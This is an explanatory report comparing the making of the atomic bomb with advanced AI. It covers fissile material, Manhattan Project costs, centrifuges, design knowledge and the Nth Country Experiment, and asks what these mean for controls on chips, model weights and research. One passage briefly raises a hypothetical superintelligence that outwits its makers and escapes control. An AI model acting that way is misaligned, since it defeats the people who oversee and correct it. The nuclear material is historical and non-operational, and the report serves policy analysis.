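# Nuclear weapons and advanced AI compared: hardware, knowledge and the control of dangerous research

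## What is compared, and what the comparison is for

Nuclear weapons are explosives that get their energy from atomic nuclei. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means general-purpose computer systems, such as those behind chatbots, that learn from data how to write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks. The two have little in common as objects, but scientists, company heads and diplomats have often compared them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that leading machine learning researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also note that the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

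People who make the comparison usually have a policy in mind. Governments tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium, plutonium and the plants that produce them, and by keeping research secret. Similar controls on chips, data centres or publications might slow the spread of dangerous AI. Whether they would work depends on what made the bomb hard to build and whether AI is hard to build for the same reasons.

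### Fission, fusion and the two kinds of bomb

The nucleus at the centre of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. In fission, a heavy nucleus splits into lighter ones and releases energy, and a neutron from outside can trigger the split. Splitting one uranium atom releases about 100 million times as much energy as burning one carbon atom. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

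A single fission is far too small to matter, but it can start an explosion because the splitting nucleus also throws out neutrons, which can split further nuclei and release more neutrons. If each fission causes on average *k* others, then after *n* rounds there are *k* to the power *n* fissions in progress. The process dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that splitting a useful share of the material means scaling up from one nucleus by more than 20 orders of magnitude. With *k* = 2, that takes about 67 doublings.

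Few substances can sustain such a chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016) lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the usual choices for weapons, and this report uses "fissile material" to mean these two. The numbers identify isotopes, which are variants of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Raising the share of uranium-235 by other means is called enrichment. Plutonium-239 hardly occurs in nature, but nuclear reactors produce it from uranium-238. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it, though the material they handle is intensely radioactive.

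The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 used fission, one with uranium-235 and the other with plutonium-239. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, adds fusion, in which the nuclei of hydrogen isotopes join and release energy. Fusion needs extreme heat and pressure, which a fission explosion supplies, so every hydrogen bomb contains an atomic bomb. In the two-stage Teller-Ulam design, radiation from the fission explosion compresses and ignites separate fusion fuel. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a hydrogen bomb is hundreds to thousands of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, seven years after its first fission explosion.

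### How an AI model comes into being

Modern AI models learn from examples instead of following rules written out by programmers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, called deep learning, for policymakers. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, the network receives an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and makes a guess. The training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make similar guesses more accurate. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to capture patterns in the data.

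This first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a later stage, post-training, developers refine the model on narrower material and reward it for the answers they want. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, labour and computing.

Training produces a file of weights, billions or trillions of numbers. Anyone with a copy can run the model, which takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

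Sastry and colleagues divide the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Algorithms include both the layout of the network and the procedure that trains it. AI also needs skilled people to devise and combine these inputs. The inputs can partly replace one another; for example, a better algorithm reaches a given level of performance with less compute. Better ideas do not obviously reduce the hardware needed to enrich uranium, but whether and how far they can matters a good deal for any control that targets only hardware.

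### Insight and grind

Ord, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes two terms for the work that a new technology demands. "Insight" is sudden progress by highly talented individuals, such as a theoretical breakthrough. "Grind" is steady progress that an organisation makes by using large amounts of money or less skilled labour. He treats them as the ends of a continuum, and most real tasks fall between them.

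The discovery of fission shows that insight can be an odd obstacle, because the difficulty of an idea depends heavily on what its finder already knows and can fall very quickly. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy split uranium in 1934 but mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that same year, but she had no proof and little influence. The world's physicists and chemists took four more years to recognize fission, which, as Ord remarks, looks simple in retrospect. In the six years before the news of fission, only Leo Szilard and Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. After the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the possibility within about a week.

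Grind is more predictable. Separating uranium-235 in bulk took enormous plants and a huge workforce, and even a rival who fully understood the principle still had to build the plants. Grind also accounts for most of the spending. Scientific work made up only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, but Ord warns against using that figure to measure how much the science mattered. Physicists' salaries were low, but no government could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war at any salary.

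AI development also combines routine work with new ideas. Once the method is settled, a large training run is almost entirely routine work. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, depended more on a new idea. According to Sastry and colleagues, its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before. The size of a budget is therefore as poor a measure of the value of ideas in AI as it is for the bomb.

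### Which inputs can a holder keep from others?

Economists call a good excludable if its holder can prevent other people from using it. Chips are excludable because anyone who wants to compute on them must own or rent them, and the owner can refuse access or, as a last resort, shut them off. Chips are also rival goods, meaning that two users cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time. Data and algorithms are excludable only while they stay private. Once they are published, copies cost almost nothing to make, and deleting the original does not remove them. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

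How hard an input is to obtain and how easily its holder can guard it are separate questions, and a control has to account for both. For the bomb, the two roughly went together, because years of industrial effort produced a scarce metal that a state could lock up, while the ideas behind it tended to leak. In AI, the effort produces a file. Klyman and Piliero observe that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Ideas do not always leak at once, either. Szilard kept quiet about the chain reaction from 1933, and Sastry and colleagues expected AI companies to share less about their algorithms, as OpenAI had already done between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

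### Two meanings of "knowing what to build"

Knowing how to build a capable AI system is different from knowing how to build one that behaves as intended, which the field calls the alignment problem. For a bomb, the two kinds of knowledge are nearly the same, because designers who could make it explode with the expected force knew, for most purposes, what it would do. Accidents and unauthorised use remained dangers, but governments met them with procedures, guards and locks. According to an essay published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers, a problem with no nuclear equivalent.

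The essay concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, but the gap between the two kinds of knowledge also exists in current systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, no training method yet dependably produces the behaviour developers want, and researchers often cannot explain why a model gave one answer and not another. One reason training is unreliable is that the quantity a training program optimises, such as accuracy in predicting the next word, only partly matches what developers want, such as a helpful and truthful assistant. Corrections can also have side effects. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed similar to those of more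 reliable models.

A laboratory could therefore copy a method for building capable AI and still not know how to make the AI safe. A restriction on research that limits knowledge of how to build capable AI may also limit what is learned about safety.

### What scholars have used the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history or theory for lessons about AI. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works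 that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties or law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. These criteria suit her aim of collecting lessons, but they favour authors who thought the analogy offered some, so we cannot tell from the sample how many scholars considered the analogy and abandoned it.

She groups the works by the problem they address:

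- The early development and governance of transformative technologies, where authors study the years from the discovery of fission to the first failed plans for international control.
- International security risks and strategy, including arms races and deterrence.
- International institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as a frequent and much-criticised model.
- Domestic safety regulation, where the precedent is the nuclear power industry, with its regulators, liability rules and incident reports.

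Critics, including Klyman and Piliero, object that the technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Klyman and Piliero grant one important similarity, that both technologies need finite physical inputs, but they stress that private firms lead AI development (firms built 51 notable models in 2023, and governments built two). They also stress that AI has no clear line between peaceful and harmful systems like the one between reactor fuel and bomb-grade uranium.

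Hatz accepts most of these differences but denies that they make the analogy useless, because scholars use it for more than copying institutions. They borrow concepts from it. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which rivals refrain from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Scholars also draw cautionary lessons, including from the differences. If a policy worked for uranium because uranium is a detectable metal, it will probably fail for software, and it is useful to know that before anyone builds an agency around it. They also use the history to widen the range of policy options. In the 1940s serious people proposed that nations hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which makes it harder to dismiss equally ambitious proposals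 for AI as unthinkable.

Klyman and Piliero's own article partly supports her. They reject nuclear policy as a model for AI, yet they recommend that the United States and China share safety technology, following the example of the warhead locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union.

Her three uses are not equally strong as evidence. The fact that statesmen once considered a bold plan shows that such plans can be considered, but not whether they would work. Borrowed concepts can carry hidden assumptions. For example, deterrence by threat of sabotage assumes that a state can tell when its rival is close to a breakthrough. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute essay expresses doubt that anything comparable will reveal the arrival of superintelligence. Cautionary lessons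 are stronger evidence, but only if they rest on a correct explanation of why a nuclear policy succeeded or failed.

That diagnosis has to come from the history of the bomb, which is better evidence than a single case usually provides because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. Ord treats their different results as something of a natural experiment, but cautions that AI may develop quite differently. How much of the difficulty of building atomic and hydrogen bombs lay in material, and how much in knowledge? Which of those difficulties does AI share, and what follows for controls on materials, facilities and research?

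## Producing fissile material: the largest cost of the first atomic bombs

The Manhattan Project's spending is a first measure of how much of the bomb's difficulty lay in producing fissile material. Ord breaks it down as follows, relying mostly on figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

| Expense | What the money bought | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium enrichment plants, a test plutonium plant, utilities | 60% |
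| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | 20% |
| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | 5% |
| Heavy water plants | A back-up material for reactors | 1% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | The bomb design laboratory | 4% |
| Other research and development | Scientific work elsewhere | 4% |
| Air Force costs | Bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 2% |

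The first four rows, which cover the production of fissile material, add up to 86% of the budget. Los Alamos and the other research come to 8%, so the project spent about eleven dollars on production for every dollar on research. The production figure includes the test plutonium plant at Oak Ridge, 1% of the budget, which the official accounts list as a laboratory. Counting it as research would still leave a ratio of more than nine to one.

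Most of the money was spent on building the plants rather than running them. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, finds that "plant" costs, which he takes to mean construction and other one-off purchases, made up 73% of spending to the end of 1945. At the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, the most expensive single facility, they made up 89%. Because the plants could go on making bombs, the average cost of the first few is a poor guide to the cost of the next. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts that average at $5 billion for each of four devices, in 1996 prices. A fifth would presumably have cost far less, but according to Wellerstein nobody seems to have kept track of the cost of an additional bomb.

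Up to August 1945 the American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Ord puts the total at 0.75% of one year's gross domestic product (GDP), with a peak of 0.4% in 1944. That was a large sum for one weapon, but it equalled only nine days of American war spending, and tanks cost three times as much. The Apollo Moon programme also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The same report shows that planners badly underestimated the cost of the bomb project. They first estimated about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946.

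Los Alamos also employed only a small share of the workforce. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a once-secret personnel report that lists 125,310 contractor employees at the peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand people in the country. At most a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos. He estimates that about half a million people worked on the project at some point during the war, far more than at the peak because workers kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month.

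Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that he deplored the tendency of scientists, himself included, to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands. Wellerstein similarly thinks Germany failed mainly because its programme never came close to industrial production. German scientists were also wrong about several things and behind on others, but he thinks this mattered far less.

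### What the budget understates

Ord warns against judging difficulty by the budget because elite scientists were scarce, and radar and other wartime projects needed them too. The United States had an unusual number, partly because of its wide network of well-funded universities and partly because Hitler had forced many Jewish scientists to flee Europe, which also weakened the German programme. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, only 1% to 2% of everyone who worked on the project.

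A cheap step can still be indispensable. Ord describes the path to a bomb as a tree of requirements, in which some steps are necessary and others are alternatives to each other. Every programme needed the idea of a chain reaction and strong political backing, but it could choose between uranium and plutonium. The idea of the chain reaction cost almost nothing, but nobody would have built Oak Ridge without it.

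Ord thinks German mistakes about reactors slowed the programme and may have contributed to its low priority. If so, a gap in knowledge was one reason the industrial effort never began, which complicates Wellerstein's account of Germany.

At the outset nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work on a large scale, so the United States paid for several at once. It also paid for the plutonium route and for heavy water plants whose product it hardly used. A country that already knew what worked could have built much less. The 86% is therefore a poor guide to what fissile material had to cost, even with the technology of the 1940s.

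### Why uranium is hard to separate and plutonium is not

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same chemistry because their atoms have the same number of electrons. They differ in mass by a little over 1%, and an enrichment plant has to use that difference to separate them. With most methods, one pass through a machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the plant feeds the enriched output into another machine and repeats the step many times.

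Most of the money at Oak Ridge went to two methods of enriching uranium, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion. The electromagnetic method adapted the mass spectrometer, a laboratory instrument that uses a magnet to sort charged atoms by mass. It was the easiest method to get working and the most expensive for the enrichment it achieved. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through very fine barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Late in the war, the project's staff realised that each method worked best over a different range of enrichment, and they linked the plants in series. Thermal diffusion, which could not have reached weapons grade on its own, did the first stage. Ord reports that this greatly improved efficiency.

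The early stages of uranium enrichment take the most work. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Power reactor fuel, which is up to 5% uranium-235, contains 19 or more. At 20% the number falls to four, and at 90%, the usual level for weapons, there is only one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Enriching uranium to 5% therefore removes more than four fifths of the uranium-238. These ratios track the work only roughly, but in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), an Associated Press article, Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security specialist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, also says that enrichment gets easier as it goes on, so a state with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done most of the work.

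Making plutonium doesn't require isotope separation, because chemists can extract it from the uranium in a reactor. But engineers still had to develop new chemical processes and carry them out on an enormous scale, with material so radioactive that nobody could stand near it. The United States built what Ord calls the world's first remotely operated plant, where operators watched their work on an early form of closed-circuit television.

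### Costly material with a simple design, or the reverse

Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The United States used plutonium in the device it tested in New Mexico in July 1945, three weeks before it bombed Hiroshima.

Uranium, however, had the advantage in design. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, with an explosive charge that drove one piece of uranium into another. Ord considers it easy to design compared with the rest of the programme. That method was too slow for plutonium, because reactors also produce some plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove and tends to start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb fizzles. The designers had to surround the plutonium with explosives that crushed it inwards more quickly. Ord calls this technique, implosion, exceptionally difficult, and doubts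 that Los Alamos would have mastered it in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

Plutonium therefore moved only part of the difficulty from industry to design, since Hanford alone cost about five times as much as Los Alamos. The Americans discovered the plutonium-240 problem only after they had committed to plutonium, and Ord suspects that they might have abandoned the route if they had foreseen it.

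Better knowledge of bomb design could also produce more bombs from the same amount of fissile material. Wellerstein recounts that after the New Mexico test, Oppenheimer suggested to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that they rework the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb into several implosion bombs. This would have taken some time, and Groves refused because he did not want to delay the weapon.

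### The centrifuge

Knowledge later made the material much cheaper to produce. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas at high speed, which separates the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. In 1941 the Americans gave this method nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion and concentrated the work in Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia. According to the Nuclear Museum, Beams's centrifuge could separate the isotopes, but it used huge amounts of energy and broke down after short runs. The Army dropped its support in January 1944.

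In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist and Soviet prisoner of war, worked out with others how to make the centrifuge run reliably. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe’s Centrifuges*, reviews R. Scott Kemp's history of the episode, *The End of Manhattan* (2012). Kemp attributes the success to a few modest mechanical changes, all of which relied on engineering solutions older than the Manhattan Project. He concludes that the wartime centrifuge failed because Beams's team never developed its preliminary design far enough, and that the manufacturing of the day could have produced a working machine. Ord agrees, saying that the American and Soviet teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then only tinkered with it. He puts the eventual centrifuge at about 50 times the efficiency of the other methods.

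Kemp shows that the necessary techniques existed by 1945. It is harder to judge whether anyone was likely to combine them by then, since many good designs look obvious afterwards. Wellerstein points out that the project tried every method of enrichment but usually gave each one to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist. When Beams pursued the wrong approach to the centrifuge, no second team was trying another.

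*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025) compares the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge with the centrifuge plants that became possible by the 1960s. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and, by 1945, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. With centrifuges, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014. Part of the difference is scale, because the United States built the Oak Ridge plant to supply more than one bomb a year. Even so, a few engineering ideas removed most of the industrial effort that had once limited enrichment to great powers, much as better algorithms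 reduce the compute that an AI system needs.

With centrifuges, a state that wants a uranium bomb no longer needs a plant so large that its rivals can hardly miss it. It still has to find uranium, build the machines and run them until they have produced enough fissile material.

### Fissile material as the barrier today

For decades, specialists regarded obtaining fissile material as the main obstacle for a new nuclear state. Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), which reprints a text from 1998, says that most states could design a first-generation bomb and calls fissile material "the major technical barrier".

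Kemp disputes that this barrier still holds. He argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls can cover, and that a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect. He therefore wants non-proliferation policy to focus on why states seek the bomb. His evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret studies by the American and British governments. The National Security Archive (2012) published a report, written more than fifty years earlier, in which the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build.

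Pakistan and Iran, two of the best-known cases, fit his argument less well because they did not start from nothing. The National Security Archive traces both countries' centrifuge technology to its theft by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A state that can build a centrifuge must also produce the material for a bomb, and it risks discovery while it does so. This can take anywhere from days to years, depending on the size of the plant, its technology and the level of enrichment.

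*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), estimates that governments held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. A state seeking its first nuclear weapon has no access to these large stocks and must normally produce its own material. The amount a state has produced also indicates how many weapons it can have, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) bases its estimates of nuclear arsenals partly on this amount.

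Iran shows both the strength of this barrier and its limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) tracks breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment capacity and its stock of enriched uranium so that breakout at its declared plants would take at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme beyond the limits. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week". By then Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that year that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it chose to.

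At that point, producing the material was no longer the slowest step. Iran would also have had to turn the uranium into a working device, which a US State Department official estimated in April 2022 would take about a year. In March 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would take several months. But breakout was so short only because Iran had spent years building centrifuges and accumulating enriched uranium. Without that stock, producing the material would again have taken longest. The Congressional Research Service cautions that breakout time does not accurately measure a state's ability to make nuclear weapons, partly because American officials long expected Iran to use secret plants. Negotiators still relied on it because it gave them something to quantify and limit, whereas it is hard to imagine a comparable limit on what Iranian engineers know.

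For the same reason, the material has become a military objective. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and President Donald Trump has suggested sending troops to seize the uranium enriched to 60%. In July 2026 the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) still described the fate of Iran's highly enriched material as uncertain. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), removing that material would leave Iran to start from uranium enriched to 20% or less, which would take longer to bring to weapons grade. But Iran would probably still have centrifuges, and it would know how to build more.

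## What bomb designers had to know, and how others learned it

How useful Iran's knowledge would be without its uranium depends on what kind of knowledge it is. A bomb programme needs correct facts and ideas in nuclear physics. A government also needs some reason to believe a bomb is possible before it will pay for the plants. Scientists and engineers then have to design a device and make it work, and they can learn part of that skill only by practice.

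### Wrong beliefs that cost years

The wartime programmes started from much the same published physics, and their scientists often reached the same ideas independently. Between May 1940 and early 1941, American, German and British physicists each worked out that plutonium should work in a bomb. They also made mistakes, and Ord's comparison of the programmes shows that a simple mistake could go uncorrected for a long time.

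A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow neutrons down, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium. British and German physicists each measured graphite and got a wrong answer, perhaps because their samples contained impurities, and both programmes gave it up. Ord thinks the right answer should not have been hard to find, but a team that already had a figure saw little reason to measure again. The Americans later told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered it and had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

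Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in an American journal in 1940, where the Germans seem to have missed it. But the Soviets mistakenly considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator formed a uniform mixture. They calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In the United States, Fermi and Szilard had realised in July 1939 that a uniform mixture was a poor choice, and Szilard found the best arrangement a few days later. The Soviets kept to uniform mixtures until 1943, when spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Soviet physicists then found the same arrangement almost immediately.

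The Americans' mistake was to assume that a uranium bomb would use slow neutrons, because uranium absorbs them more readily. Such a bomb would fizzle, since the heat would drive the uranium apart before the reaction had gone far. For two years the Americans did not consider fast neutrons. A French physicist had estimated in 1939 that a bomb would need many tons of uranium. In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, considered fast neutrons and concluded that a bomb would need only a tiny fraction of that amount. The British sent a report on their work to Washington, but the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and his visit helped to bring about a serious American effort. The United States then spent more than a hundred times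 as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

It is hard to say how many years each mistake delayed the work. The Soviet Union cut the priority of its programme after the German invasion in 1941 and had very little uranium, so a correct theory of reactors might have gone unused until 1943 anyway. In Germany, if Wellerstein is right, the lack of an industrial effort mattered far more than any scientific error. The American case is clearer because funding followed the idea. In every case the mistake was easy to correct for anyone in contact with people who had the right answer. Allies corrected the British and the Americans, and spies corrected the Soviets, but the Germans had nobody to tell them about graphite.

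### The secret that a bomb was possible

Ord counts the fact that atomic weapons were feasible among the most important secrets of the war, although it amounts to a single yes or no. Governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades to build, or how much it would cost, even to the nearest power of ten. In 1939 Niels Bohr said a bomb could never be built without turning the United States into one huge factory.

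Ord likens the decision to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. Suppose a government values a bomb at three times its cost. If it thinks the project has a one in four chance of success, it can expect to get back only three quarters of what it spends, so it should stay out. If it knows the project will succeed, it should go ahead, even though the physics and the price are the same.

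The United States and Germany both faced this gamble and chose differently. Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime research, had three successive National Academy of Sciences committees study the question, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. Only the third said explicitly that a weapon might be possible within a reasonable time, and in October 1941 Bush obtained President Roosevelt's initial approval. Germany decided against a project on that scale at roughly the same time. Neither side had yet seen a chain reaction, which Fermi's group first achieved in December 1942.

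Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb could be built, which the United States could not keep secret once it used one. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards, as it had done on a smaller scale in 1942. Ord attributes the expansion to this proof, but it was probably not the only reason, because the Soviet Union also now had a rival with the bomb and no longer had a war to fight.

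France is a clearer example. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes a feeling there in the early post-war years that only a superpower could build a bomb. The successful British test of October 1952 undermined that belief by showing that a middle-sized country could afford one, though by then nobody doubted the physics. In 1954 the French government committed itself to building a bomb.

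The Soviets also knew which methods had worked. They had an official American report on the project and a description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. These gave them the confidence to pursue fewer methods in parallel than the Americans had.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s American officials wanted to know how much of the remaining difficulty of building a bomb lay in its design. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts called the next possible one the "Nth country." In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned a few young physicists to design a bomb without access to secret information. The National Security Archive published newly declassified records of the experiment in 2025.

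The laboratory began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that the laboratory picked the three, all trained physicists, for their ignorance of nuclear weapons. They had to design an explosive with a "militarily significant" yield that a small nation could build in small numbers to affect its foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including time on the laboratory's computers. An informal committee oversaw them but communicated only in writing, because the managers feared that the physicists might learn from a raised eyebrow whether they were on the right track.

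The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The team had a first complete design at the end of 1965, submitted a final draft in December 1966 and reached a "hypothetical test", with no explosion, in April 1967. The project took about three person-years of work. The team chose an implosion bomb partly because it was the more interesting problem, although they admitted that they could have finished the simpler gun type much sooner. Two reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might not choose a design for that reason.

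Dobson and Selden did not learn whether their design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. State Department officials called it a workable design. At a briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank thought not, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

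The experiment is good evidence that secrecy could not prevent a small, able group from designing a fission bomb. It is weaker evidence of what wartime physicists could have done with the literature of 1939. Dobson and his colleagues pointed out that, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Outsiders also have to take the laboratory's verdict largely on trust, because government reviewers removed the technical conclusions from the released reports.

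The team also didn't have to build anything. An appendix to their report assumed that the Nth country would have factories for the weapon and called plutonium production the major expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, with a staff of several hundred. The team believed their design was good enough to need no test, and experienced weapons designers, who could draw on many real explosions, confirmed this. A new nuclear state would have no such experts to check its design, so it would have to trust its own calculations or test the bomb.

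### Skill that documents do not carry

Frank doubted that a country could become a nuclear power by obtaining a few pieces of paper. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, turn this doubt into a general argument. In definitions quoted by Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they describe explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge, which they illustrate with riding a bicycle, has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Berkeley scientists published many papers on it, but laboratories elsewhere often failed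 to build one until they hired somebody who had worked at Berkeley.

If bomb design depends on skill of this kind, the skill could disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

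Their evidence begins with Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there, because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once the fissile material was available. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical work that the physicists had taken for granted. Implosion also required them to work on the physics of fluids. They made little headway until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert, supplied the intuition they had not gained from mathematics.

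MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who by then had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions. The designers insisted that the programs left out important physics and that using them took judgement. A newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers by one estimate, and about seventy by another. One designer tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up.

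The third body of evidence is the record of other countries. The dates below come from MacKenzie's book, which reprints the article, and cover the production of fissile material as well as design.

| Country | Start of development | First test | Years | Help with design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
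| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some data in papers that Soviet advisers had shredded |

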